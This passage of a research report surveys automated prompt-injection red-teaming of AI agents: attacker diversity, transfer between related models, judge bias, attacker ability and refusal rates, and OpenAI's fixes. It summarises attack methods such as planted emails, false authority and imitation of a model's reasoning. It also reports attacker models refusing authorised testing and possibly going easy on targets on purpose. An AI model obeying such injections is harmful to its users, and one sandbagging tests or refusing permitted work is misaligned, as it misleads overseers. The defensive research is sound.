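| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, working through the catalogue | 42.9% | 31 |

Climbing the Hill had the most successes but covered ten fewer techniques than the attacker with the fewest successes. Over 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. A developer who saw only the success rates would choose Climbing the Hill, and would learn a lot about how the agent handles false claims of authority but less about how it handles other techniques.

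AutoPI's lead is smaller than the table suggests. When Damianakis and Psounis compared the attackers at 98 successes each, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI also has an advantage because it writes its attacks from the same catalogue that is later used to score them. On a diversity measure that doesn't use the catalogue, AutoPI led in the scenarios that the benchmark's standard attack hadn't broken, but PIMiner matched or beat it over the full set of scenarios. Even AutoPI's long sweep missed three techniques that worked for other attackers, so a company that wants the widest range should run more than one attacker.

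AutoPI's coverage is also limited to strategy. It writes only text, and the benchmark fixes where that text goes and what harm it should cause. Covering 31 of 34 techniques is thorough for strategy, but it leaves several other dimensions untested, including the placement of the text and the type of harm.

The technique counts include only techniques that succeeded, so they are hard to interpret when the agent is secure. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios using nine techniques, and Climbing the Hill broke 5 using seven. The agent may resist the other 25 techniques, or the attacker may have used them badly. A tester therefore needs a record of what the attacker tried as well as what worked.

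Nobody has yet trained an agent on AutoPI's attacks to see whether the wider range gives better protection. Damianakis and Psounis leave that for future work.

### What a count of successful attacks can support

A single verified success proves that the agent can fail in that way. Further successes with the same strategy show how reliably the attack works and on how many tasks. This helps a developer decide what to repair first and later check whether the repair worked. Thousands of examples may also be useful for training if they aren't all alike.

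The number of successful attacks doesn't show how many different weaknesses there are. In one ASPIRE test, quoted by Damianakis and Psounis, a search that concentrated on known weaknesses succeeded in 45.5% of its attempts and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search for new weaknesses succeeded in only 40.0% but found 81. ASPIRE also tested three defences. The defence that lowered the success rate most removed 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while another removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least once, so an attacker can have as many working methods as before even when the success rate falls.

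A count of zero needs even more care. He, Mitra and colleagues don't treat a failed attempt as proof of security. Their system produces a map that separates confirmed vulnerabilities from partial successes, failed attempts and combinations that nobody has tried. If the bakery's software company reported 5,000 successful attacks, all by email and all aimed at payments, such a map would show them all in one small area. The owner could ask the company to fix that weakness first, and then to test attacks through the scanned invoices and the calendar.

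## What happens when attacker and target share a training lineage

The company that sells the bakery's agent will probably test it with a model it already pays for, which may be closely related to the model inside the agent. That model might be unusually good at predicting how the agent will react to an email. It might also overlook calendar invitations as a way to attack, for the same reason that the agent trusts them.

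Two models share a training lineage when they have starting weights, data, a developer or methods in common. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training.) The relation comes in degrees:

- They have the same weights, so one model plays both roles. VeriGrey's designers did this when they had each target model write the attacks on itself.
- They have the same starting model. GPT-Red began with the weights of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then trained it to attack a range of models that included GPT-5.5.
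- They have the same developer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which met as attacker and target in PIMiner's tests, come from one company that may reuse data and safety methods.
- One learned from the other's output. This can link models from rival companies.

A model can be trained against one attacker and then become the starting point for the next. OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors to train each of its main models since GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.5 had already learned to resist those attacks when it became the starting point for GPT-Red. GPT-Red's attacks then helped train GPT-5.6. If none of these attackers tried a particular strategy, that strategy may be missing from the training of every model in the line.

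A shared lineage could affect a test in three ways. The attacker may succeed more often because it behaves like the target, it may miss what the target misses, and a judge related to the target may grade the target's failures too leniently. An attacker could break 80% of scenarios because of its similarity to the target and still never propose an attack that an unrelated model would try early.

### Whether related attackers succeed more often

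One attacker's success rates can't settle this. With Claude Opus 4.7 as its attacker, PIMiner did far worse against Claude Opus 4.5 than against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker may share Opus 4.5's blind spots, or Opus 4.5 may just be harder to fool. To tell these apart, testers need attackers from two developers and must run both against both developers' agents. Suppose they got these invented results:

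| Attacker | Success against developer A's agent | Success against developer B's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's model | 40% | 70% |
| Developer B's model | 30% | 75% |

Both attackers do worse against A's agent than against B's, A's attacker by 30 points and B's attacker by 45. With enough scenarios, that 15-point difference would be evidence that related attackers have an advantage, because it isn't explained by A's agent being harder for everyone or by one attacker being better in general.

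*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports enough results for a rough version of this comparison. He, Wen and colleagues trained a small attacker, Qwen2.5-3B, to jailbreak chat models over several turns. Before training, it succeeded on 45% of requests against its relative Qwen2.5-7B and 23% against Llama-3.1-8B, a gap of 22 points. Four other methods used GPT-4o as the attacker, which comes from a different developer than either target, and they also succeeded more often against the Qwen model, by 5 to 42 points. The Qwen attacker's gap is well inside that range, so these results show no sign of a family advantage, although the four methods' gaps vary so much that they could hide a modest one.

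Training against the target made a clearer difference. After training against each target separately, the attacker succeeded on 88% of requests against Qwen2.5-7B and 80% against Llama-3.1-8B. A version trained against a third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, succeeded on only 56% against Llama. So if a company's attacker does well against a related agent, the company should first check whether the attacker was trained against that agent.

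In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, GPT-5 attacked an agent built on GPT-5, the closest relation possible. It succeeded in under 5% of attempts, compared with about 45% against an agent built on the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Any advantage GPT-5 may have had in attacking a copy of itself was far too small to make up for the difference between the targets.

GPT-Red is the most prominent case of a related attacker, and it found attacks that imitate its target's own reasoning. A model that reasons in the same style might find such imitation easier, but academics independently discovered the same kind of attack, so a shared lineage isn't necessary. GPT-Red's other results don't isolate the effect of lineage either. Every target model OpenAI names is one of its own, and OpenAI's description of the attack on the vending-machine agent doesn't identify the agent's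 model. GPT-Red might do just as well against Claude or Gemini, or much worse. To find out, OpenAI would have to give it equal practice on another developer's agent.

### Whether attacks carry over between related models

Researchers have done more work on transfer, which is when an attack developed on one model also works on another. Suppose an attacker model writes an email, refines it by testing it on a cheap open model, and sends it to the bakery's agent. The open model is the "source" of the attack. Transfer studies compare the source with the final target, so they don't directly test whether the attacker model's lineage matters.

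Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. Responses scored higher the more harmful and useful they were. A prompt's strength on a model was the average score of its ten responses, and the prompt counted as a success if the best response received at least half the maximum score.

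The similarity score for two models was based on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, each model had a list of the 100 other prompts it represented most similarly in its internal calculations. The score is the number of prompts that appear on both models' lists, divided by the number that appear on at least one. If two models' lists had 50 prompts in common every time, the models would score 50/150, or 0.33.

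Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was never poor for highly similar pairs of models but ranged from good to bad for less similar ones, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. They report 380 pairs, but this counts each pair in both directions. They averaged the two directions, so there are 190 distinct comparisons, all drawn from the same 20 models.

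Angell and colleagues' second experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the similarity between models instead of just observing it. They trained three models on answers that a model from another family had given to harmless questions. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the newly trained model then worked better on the model it had learned from. Models from different companies can therefore come to share vulnerabilities through training on harmless text, and may be more alike than their brand names suggest. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should add safeguards outside the model instead of relying on its training alone.

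*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* took attacks on agents running Qwen3-4B and replayed them on seven other models, using 20 scenarios in which the attacks had worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time. The attacks succeeded in 22–36% of attempts against three larger Qwen models, but in under 2% against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks designed for many scenarios at once succeeded 7.7% of the time.

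There are two reasons to be cautious about what looks like a clear family effect. First, these attacks surround the harmful request with strings of odd characters found by a white-box search. Such strings probably depend on details of how a model breaks up and represents text, which its relatives are likely to share. The experiment didn't replay attacks written in ordinary language by an attacker model. Second, there was little room for attacks to transfer to GPT-5, since even those developed directly against it rarely worked.

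### Why the family name is a poor guide

Results for readable attacks are much less clear-cut. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B and replayed them on other models. Some targets were easier to jailbreak than others even with the original prompts, before any refinement on Qwen2.5-14B. The last column of the table therefore subtracts the original prompts' success rate for the six smaller open models in their main comparison.

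| Target | Developer | Original prompts | Refined on Qwen2.5-14B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-9B | Google | 15.7% | 43.9% | 28.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba, as for the source | 35.4% | 60.6% | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba, as for the source | 18.8% | 41.9% | 23.1 |
| Yi-6B | 01.AI | 33.8% | 56.3% | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral AI | 24.1% | 44.4% | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 21.4% | 41.2% | 19.8 |

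Qwen3.5-9B had the highest final rate, but it was also the easiest target before any refinement, so its final rate may not reflect a family effect. The average gain was about 24 points for the two Qwen models and 23 for the other four, and the largest gain was on a Google model. Transfer to commercial models was weaker, at 20.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wu and colleagues point out that this might reflect filters around those products as well as differences between the models.

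Their results also complicate the finding that strong attacks transfer better. Of the two search methods they used, the one that did better on the source model transferred less well to every target. Both findings can hold, because Angell and colleagues ranked individual prompts, while this result compares search methods. But a company shouldn't assume that the search method that works best on its practice model will also work best against its product.

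Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tested for family bias differently in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They generated a large pool of jailbreaks on four small open models and selected 500 prompts that worked on as many of the four as possible. They then rebuilt the set without one model family and tested it on other models from that family. If attacks depended on lineage, the rebuilt set should have done much worse.

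Leaving out models from the target's own family barely lowered the attacks' success rate. Without the Llama models, success against Llama-3.1-70B fell from 93.8% to 93.6%. Without the Gemma model, success fell by 1.6 percentage points against one larger Gemma model and 0.6 against another. Zhang and colleagues also ran every version of one conversational attack on all four small models, and the versions did not work notably better on the models they were made for.

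The selection method partly explains this result, because choosing prompts that work on several models removes the ones that work on only one family. Success rates above 90% also make a lineage effect hard to detect. The exception was Llama3-8B-RR, a much more resistant model, on which success fell from 7.0% to 5.6%. The drop is a fifth of the successful attacks but only seven of the 500 prompts, so it could easily be chance. Repeating the test on more models that resist most attacks would be more informative.

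Attackers trained by reinforcement learning can also work against models from other families. Nellessen and Kachman report that Slingshot, trained against a Qwen model, succeeded in 56.0% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39.2% against Meta-SecAlign-8B without further training. It almost never worked against Llama 4 Maverick or the GPT and Claude models they tried. In work by He and colleagues, a Qwen attacker trained against both gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B jailbroke GPT-4o on 96.7% of requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 93.1%, within five tries. GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b are both from OpenAI, but neither training target came from Google, Gemini's developer.

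These studies suggest that attacks made of odd character strings tend to work only within a model family, while attacks in readable language often transfer to other families. How well the readable attacks transfer seems to depend more on the target's general resistance than on its maker. This reading is tentative because the studies use different targets and judges, and most of them test chatbots rather than agents.

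### Whether related judges are lenient

A judge model that scores models from its own training lineage too leniently would count some successful attacks on them as failures, and the attacker would get no credit for those attacks.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, GPT-5-mini judged whether attacks succeeded against GPT-5, a related model, and Qwen3-4B, an unrelated one. It wrongly counted about 15% of failed attacks on GPT-5 as successes, compared with over 95% of those on Qwen3-4B. These rates are derived from the published figures. GPT-5-mini caught every successful attack, so all its errors were false alarms. For GPT-5, false alarms made up 14.1% of all verdicts and 70.6% of "success" verdicts, so it predicted success in about 20% of cases (14.1/0.706), and attacks actually succeeded in about 6% of all cases. The other 94% were failed attacks, which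 gives the false-alarm rate of about 15% (14.1/94).

So GPT-5-mini was far more suspicious of the unrelated model. But the judge saw only each agent's first response, and a small model may say it will follow the attacker's instructions and then fail to carry them out. This would produce false alarms whatever the judge's lineage. If the judge were lenient toward GPT-5, it should also have missed some successful attacks on it. It missed none, although there were few to miss.

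Wu and colleagues scored the same attacks on Qwen2.5-14B with two judges, a specialised model called Octopus and a general Qwen model. For their more successful search method, success rates were 0.5 to 1.8 points lower with the Qwen judge across three sets of prompts. A slight bias towards its own family could explain the gap, but so could a slightly stricter standard for success on every model. To distinguish these explanations, we'd need both judges' scores on an unrelated target and confirmation that Octopus wasn't built on a Qwen model.

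Testers can reduce the risk through their choice of judge. Angell and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, so no target shared a developer with the judge. For agents, a program can often replace the judge. Slingshot used the target model as its judge, but only to guide the attacker during training. The test software determined success from the tools the agent had used. Lineage matters more for failures like a misleading summary. For these, people should check a sample of the judge's verdicts on both related and unrelated agents.

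### What transfer can't show about blind spots

Every transfer test starts with an attack that someone has already proposed, so it can show that an email written for one agent also fools another, but not which attacks a model related to the target would never propose. A developer could have perfect transfer data for 10,000 emails and still not know that its attacker model never tries an attack through the calendar.

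The choice of practice target can also narrow the search for attacks. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, many successful attacks on Qwen3-4B used false authority to override the user's task. Those attacks mostly failed on GPT-5, where successful attacks fitted in with the task instead. A tester who developed attacks only on Qwen3-4B might therefore never look for the kind that works on GPT-5.

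To see why blind spots matter, suppose the bakery's agent has 100 different failures waiting to be found. One attacker finds 60 and another finds 50. The number found by at least one of them is 60 + 50, minus the number found by both:

| Relation between the two searches | Found by both | Found by at least one | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| Heavily overlapping | 45 | 65 | 35 |

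If the searches are independent, 30 of the second attacker's 50 failures (60%) should overlap with the first attacker's, leaving 20 new ones. If 45 overlap, it adds only five. Each attacker's success rate is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the rates alone whether the second attacker was worth using.

A real company wouldn't know there were 100 failures. It might estimate the total the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap. If the overlap is 30 failures, the estimate is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, which is correct. If the overlap is 45, the estimate is about 67. The company would then believe it had found 65 of 67 failures, when it had missed 35.

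Heavy overlap between the failures that related attackers find doesn't prove that their shared lineage is the cause, because some failures are easier for any attacker to find. Suppose a target has 100 failures, 50 easy to find and 50 hard, and each of two unrelated attackers finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 50 in total. If their searches are otherwise independent, they should have about 41 failures in common (50 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.1²), compared with 25 if all failures were equally hard to find. So overlap between related attackers is weak evidence of a lineage effect until we compare it with the overlap between unrelated ones.

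### An experiment that would measure the overlap

An experiment to measure the effect of lineage would use target agents from at least two developers and several attackers from each. The attackers would get the same scenarios, information and number of tries. They would also need similar ability, since a large gap could hide the effect of lineage. Each attacker would run more than once, because even two runs of the same model won't find exactly the same failures.

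The testers would then sort the verified successes by place, harmful goal and strategy, so that a reworded email didn't count as a new failure. They would also need failures found by people and by other search methods, because otherwise they couldn't count a weakness that every model missed. The main result would compare how many failures two related attackers both miss with how many a related attacker and an unrelated one both miss. The testers should also keep the unsuccessful attempts, to distinguish an attacker that never tried the calendar from one that wrote a poor invitation.

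The AutoPI comparison counted the techniques that worked for each of several attackers, but it compared search methods, not lineages. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people but didn't show which scenarios each side broke. The transfer studies replay existing attacks. None of these published results can show how much a shared lineage adds to the overlap, so the danger of shared blind spots is plausible but still unmeasured in this work.

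A company can learn something about its own product without waiting for the full experiment by running a second attacker from another developer on the same agent and counting the new kinds of failure. For an unreleased model, this may require a joint test with another laboratory. If the second attacker finds only rewordings of known attacks, the two attackers may share a blind spot, or there may be little left to find, and the company can't tell which from the count alone. The bakery's software company could then ask a person to spend a day testing the calendar and the scanned invoices.

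## Whether the attacker model is able and willing

Suppose the bakery's software company runs 10,000 attacks on its agent and none succeeds. The company can't tell from the success rate alone whether the agent is secure, the attacker model was too weak to find the failures, or the attacker model declined to write most of the attacks.

### How success depends on ability

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker's success depends on its own general ability and its target's. They tested more than 600 pairs, drawn from 22 open models as attackers and 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attackers used up to four jailbreak methods, including PAIR and TAP, to try to get answers to 50 forbidden requests. For each pair, the researchers kept the best method's result,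 with about 25 tries per request. They measured ability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law.

An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. Success fell as the target's score rose, slowly up to about 62%, the best attacker's score, and quickly beyond that.

The researchers then fitted a curve for each target, relating attack success to the gap between the two scores. To measure the gap, they converted each score to log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), and subtracted the target's from the attacker's. This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 89% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 20% to 30%. For most targets the curve is S-shaped: a much stronger attacker nearly always succeeds, a much weaker one seldom does, and small differences matter most in between. In the paper's plots, attackers that trail by more than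 3.5 on this scale never succeed on more than 20% of requests. A gap of 3.5 is roughly the difference between an attacker scoring 20% and a target scoring 89%.

To forecast how human testers will fare, Panfilov and colleagues treated a person as an attacker with a fixed score of 89.8% and used a median curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.73 × gap − 0.79))

By this formula, a person would succeed on 31% of requests against a target with the same score, 11% against one that scores 95%, and under 1% against one that scores 99%. The researchers conclude that human red-teaming will become ineffective as models pass human ability.

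The direction of this forecast is more believable than its exact numbers. The paper lists separate fits for 23 targets that follow the trend, and 22 of them imply more than 31% success when attacker and target have equal scores, with a median of about 77%. Using that median would raise the forecast against the 95% target from 11% to nearly 50%. The study also didn't test any human attackers. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people reuse tricks they learned on earlier requests, which their four methods don't do.

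### Where the curve fits badly

Four early Llama models are far harder to break than their exam scores predict. An attacker with the same score as its target would succeed on about 94% of requests against Qwen2.5-72B but under 2% against Llama-2-7B, according to the fitted curves. The target's safety training can therefore matter more than the gap in ability between attacker and target. That training may also make models refuse harmless requests, which Llama 2 models are known for doing.

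The fit is also poor for some of the most capable targets. The curve explains about 79% of the variation in success against Qwen2.5-72B, but only 31% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29% against OpenAI's o3. Every attacker was weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so success rates against them had less room to vary, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the forecast for human testers is about targets like these two.

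An exam score is a crude measure of skill at attacking. Scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted success better than scores in science and mathematics, as one would expect if jailbreaking a chatbot resembles persuasion. Exam scores also don't reflect whether a model has been trained to attack. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes trained attackers with only a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models. PISmith's attacker, with 4 billion parameters, would have looked unpromising if judged by an exam score.

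The study also covers only chat jailbreaks, and attacking an agent may depend on more mundane skills, such as formatting tool calls correctly. *RedCodeAgent* (2025), a system that attacks coding agents, succeeded 58% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B as its underlying model and 74% with GPT-4o. More than a third of the Llama model's tool calls failed because it formatted them wrongly. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that almost never made that mistake, reached 72%.

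### A test with agents

The best evidence on agents comes from Google DeepMind. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, built 100 scenarios in which planted text tries to make an agent use a tool that has nothing to do with the user's task. In one, the agent is booking a tutoring session and the attacker wants it to log someone's blood pressure. Sixteen copies of the attacker model work on each scenario at once and share notes. The table shows the share of scenarios they broke within 150 tries:

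| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 99% |

The bottom two targets are Chinese open models. The paper reports Gemini 3.8 Flash against 3.6 Flash twice, at 89% and 83%, so differences of a few points mean little.

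The row for Gemini 4 Argon shows how a weak attacker can make a target look safer than it is. A tester who had only Gemini 3.8 Flash would have found no failures in 100 scenarios. By the usual statistics, that puts the true failure rate below about 3%, but only for that attacker. Argon broke 13% of the same scenarios, and 34% with its full budget of 320 tries. Testing the attacker on an easier target first wouldn't have revealed the problem, because Gemini 3.8 Flash broke most of the scenarios against 3.6 Flash.

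These results support half of what Panfilov and colleagues found. Argon was the best attacker against every target, but the target's ability predicts attack success less reliably. Wang and colleagues, who built PIMiner, found that the more capable GPT models generally resist injections better. But although Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do well on ordinary benchmarks, even the weakest attacker succeeded against them in over 90% of scenarios. When the three Gemini models in the table attacked copies of themselves, with no gap in ability, they succeeded in 83%, 27% and 13% of scenarios. Much of the difference must come from how Google trained each one.

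The figures don't estimate how often real thefts would succeed. The actions were harmless, and a model might refuse a request involving a payment but not one involving a blood-pressure reading. Google also switched off the safeguards that sit outside its own models.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are better at hacking in general are also better at attacking agents. Of the five attackers compared, Argon scored highest on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, with 87%, followed by GLM-5.3 with 54%. But GLM-5.3 did no better at attacking Argon than Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, so the evidence for the link comes largely from one model.

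They also say that human red-teaming may be close to saturation, which would fit the forecast that people will lose ground. Their evidence is that attacks from the public contest described by Dziemian and colleagues now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, those were old attacks replayed on new models, and nobody asked the contestants to try again.

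### How often models refuse to attack

A capable model is no use as an attacker if it refuses the task. Safety training teaches models to refuse requests for harmful text, and a request to write a jailbreak looks like one. How often they refuse seems to depend heavily on the task. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports a preliminary trial with GPT-4, now an old model. *ATTCK-R* gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 jailbreak goals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied requests for help from student teams defending computer networks in a sanctioned competition. In *PentestEval* (2025), models wrote code to exploit software flaws, and in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), they ran penetration tests described to them as authorised.

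| Task | Models | Refused or not completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing jailbreaks | GPT-4 | About 85% | Owiredu-Ashley |
| Writing jailbreaks | Llama-3.3-70B | 79–84% | *ATTCK-R* |
| Defending a network | Three models from 2024 | 12.2% of 2,390 requests | Campbell and colleagues |
| Exploiting software flaws | Several | 0.9% of 648 runs | *PentestEval* |
| Penetration testing | Four models | No lasting refusals in 400 runs | *How Reliable Are AI Attackers* |

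So models appear far more willing to attack software than to jailbreak other models. The comparison is rough because the models and years differ. There are also exceptions, such as in the experiments for *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), where safety guardrails stopped some penetration tests before they began.

Refusal also isn't universal among recent models asked to attack agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* warns that safety-trained attackers may refuse, but GPT-5 served as an attacker in that study, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for PIMiner. The *ATTCK-R* team, however, found only the Qwen-3 family willing across its full range of jailbreak goals. In that team's tests, Llama-3.3-70B finished at most 21 of 100 goals, mostly with weak attacks. A tester could easily mistake that result for a lack of ability, but the same model was among the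 highest-scoring attackers in the capability study after the researchers removed its refusals.

Telling the model that the work is authorised doesn't reliably help. In the student competition, models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. People may mention it more often when they ask for something risky, but when Campbell and colleagues reworded the same requests without the claim, refusals fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreak attempts. This makes testing harder for honest testers, but the suspicion is understandable because anyone can claim to have the owner's permission and the model can't check.

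### How refusals distort the results

If testers count a refusal by the attacker as a failed attack, the target looks safer than it is:

measured success rate = (1 − attacker's refusal rate) × success rate of the attacks it writes

Suppose an attacker model refuses to write 85% of the emails it is asked for, and 20% of the ones it does write fool the bakery's agent. The measured success rate would be 3%. In Owiredu-Ashley's main experiment, even an attacker built to avoid refusals declined three times in 15 conversations, always when the target was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini faced fewer attacks than it should have. Testers can avoid this error by logging the attacker's refusals separately.

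Half-hearted attacks are harder to log. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four reasoning models by telling them to jailbreak nine chat models in conversation. DeepSeek-R1 obtained answers with the highest harm grade on 90% of 70 requests, but it often withdrew on ethical grounds once it noticed that it had succeeded. Qwen3-235B obtained them on only 13%. It tended to reveal its tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A model might also deliberately go easy on its target, a concern that Panfilov and colleagues raise as testing shifts from people to models.

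### What developers allow, and for whom

OpenAI's usage policies let users conduct penetration testing and security research but restrict breaking into systems without authorisation, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the models themselves should behave, which includes maximising users' freedom as far as is "safe and feasible". A model that errs on the side of safety can therefore refuse work that the usage policies allow.

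OpenAI addresses refusals by vetting users. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that this specialised model completed 95% of high-risk security requests in an OpenAI test, and that only professionals in the higher tier of a vetting programme can use it. A successor announced in November 2026, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that, similarly, only a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's full abilities. These programmes are mainly for finding flaws in software, so GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95% completion rate doesn't show that it would write prompt injections as readily.

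Developers can also use helpful-only models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse. They keep these for internal use and sometimes share them with government testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the UK's AI Security Institute received helpful-only variants for testing safeguards against biological misuse. It doesn't say whether the institute used them to write attacks or as the targets of attacks. The same account describes CAISI using the ChatGPT Agent product to help find the product's own vulnerabilities, so government testers don't always need a special model. OpenAI (2026) notes that some private evaluators also work with lowered safeguards.

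Everyone else has to choose between a strong closed model that may refuse and an open model that is probably weaker. Panfilov and colleagues faced this limit. All their attackers were open models, and they used the strongest closed models only as targets. *ATTCK-R* used no attacker larger than Qwen3-32B, and it calls for controlled facilities where outside researchers could test frontier models without releasing attack tools widely.

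How much a weaker attacker misses depends on the agent. In Google's tests, three open models broke 85% to 91% of scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, not far behind Argon's 97%. Against Argon, they broke between none and about 3%, compared with 13% when Argon was the attacker. A small firm whose agent is easy to fool can learn that by testing it with an open model. As the agent improves, an open model will miss more of the failures a stronger attacker would catch, and those are the ones the firm most needs help to find.

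A library of attack strategies can make up for some of the difference. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, an attacker built on the same model broke 9% of scenarios without a library, 27% with one prepared in advance, and 39% when it started with an empty library and added each success. But Argon also improved when it recorded its successes, from 65% to 95%.

Criminals without special access can choose from much the same models, so a test with the best open attacker model at least covers what many of them could use. These models improve with every release. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing products whenever a much stronger open model comes out. The bakery's software company could do so the same day thieves get the model.

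## Whether finding attacks makes agents safer

Suppose an attacker model writes an email that gets the bakery's agent to pay the flour money into a stranger's account. Discovering this attack makes the owner safer only if somebody acts on it. The model's developer can retrain the model on this attack and others like it. The company that sells the agent can add a filter, a separate program that removes suspicious text from the mail before the agent reads it. The company can also reduce the agent's permissions, for example by letting it pay only suppliers on an approved list, or change the product so that invoices arrive through a page where suppliers log in instead of an open inbox.

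The software company probably rents its model from a large developer. If so, it can make the last three changes itself, but it has to report the attack and wait for the developer to retrain the model.

Repairs outside the model depend on knowing how the attack got in. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich et al., 2026) describes a system that looks for an attack's route, which consists of the source that holds the planted text and the tool that brings it to the agent. When the system finds a route, it temporarily blocks it, for instance by restricting the tool, so that it doesn't keep rediscovering the easiest way in as it continues searching. The researchers don't intend these blocks as permanent repairs, but a list of routes is a good start for a developer deciding which permissions to remove.

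### The Atlas update

OpenAI's December 2025 update to its Atlas browser agent is an early public example of the whole cycle. OpenAI trained an attacker that could test each draft attack in a simulator, which returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker had an advantage over criminals. In the example the company published, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

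After the attacker found its new class of injections, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model, focusing on the attacks that still worked, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around it. Records of successful attacks can also reveal gaps in monitoring or in the agent's safety instructions, which are often quicker to fix than the model. OpenAI says it can respond to real-world attacks in the same way.

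The announcement doesn't give success rates from before and after the update, so it shows that a company can find attacks and fix the weaknesses they exploit, but not how much the fix helped. OpenAI also says there that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and advises users to stay logged out of sites the agent doesn't need, check its confirmation requests carefully, and give it narrow tasks.

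### What GPT-Red's attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI published much more about GPT-5.6, which practised during its training on attacks that GPT-Red had written. These are the main results from OpenAI's paper and its announcement:

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | An OpenAI attacker specialising in them | Under 10% succeed, down from about 95% on GPT-5.1 |
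| Direct injections in environments kept out of training | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeed |
| Indirect injections in the copied public contest | GPT-Red, with practice on GPT-5.6 | Under 4% succeed |
| Strong attacks, datasets and one whole domain kept out of training | GPT-Red | The model resists between just over 50% and 89% |
| Replayed attacks from the public contest | People | None succeed |

The imitation attacks are the clearest example of a repair. After OpenAI trained against them, resistance rose from 5.2% to 95.9%, according to the paper, so about 4% still succeeded.

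The 0.05% figure is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts at direct injection, so it understates the risk from an attacker who knows which kind of attack works best and uses it. The imitation attacks succeeded about 4% of the time in their own test, or about 80 times as often, though the tests differ and some of those successes may be grading errors.

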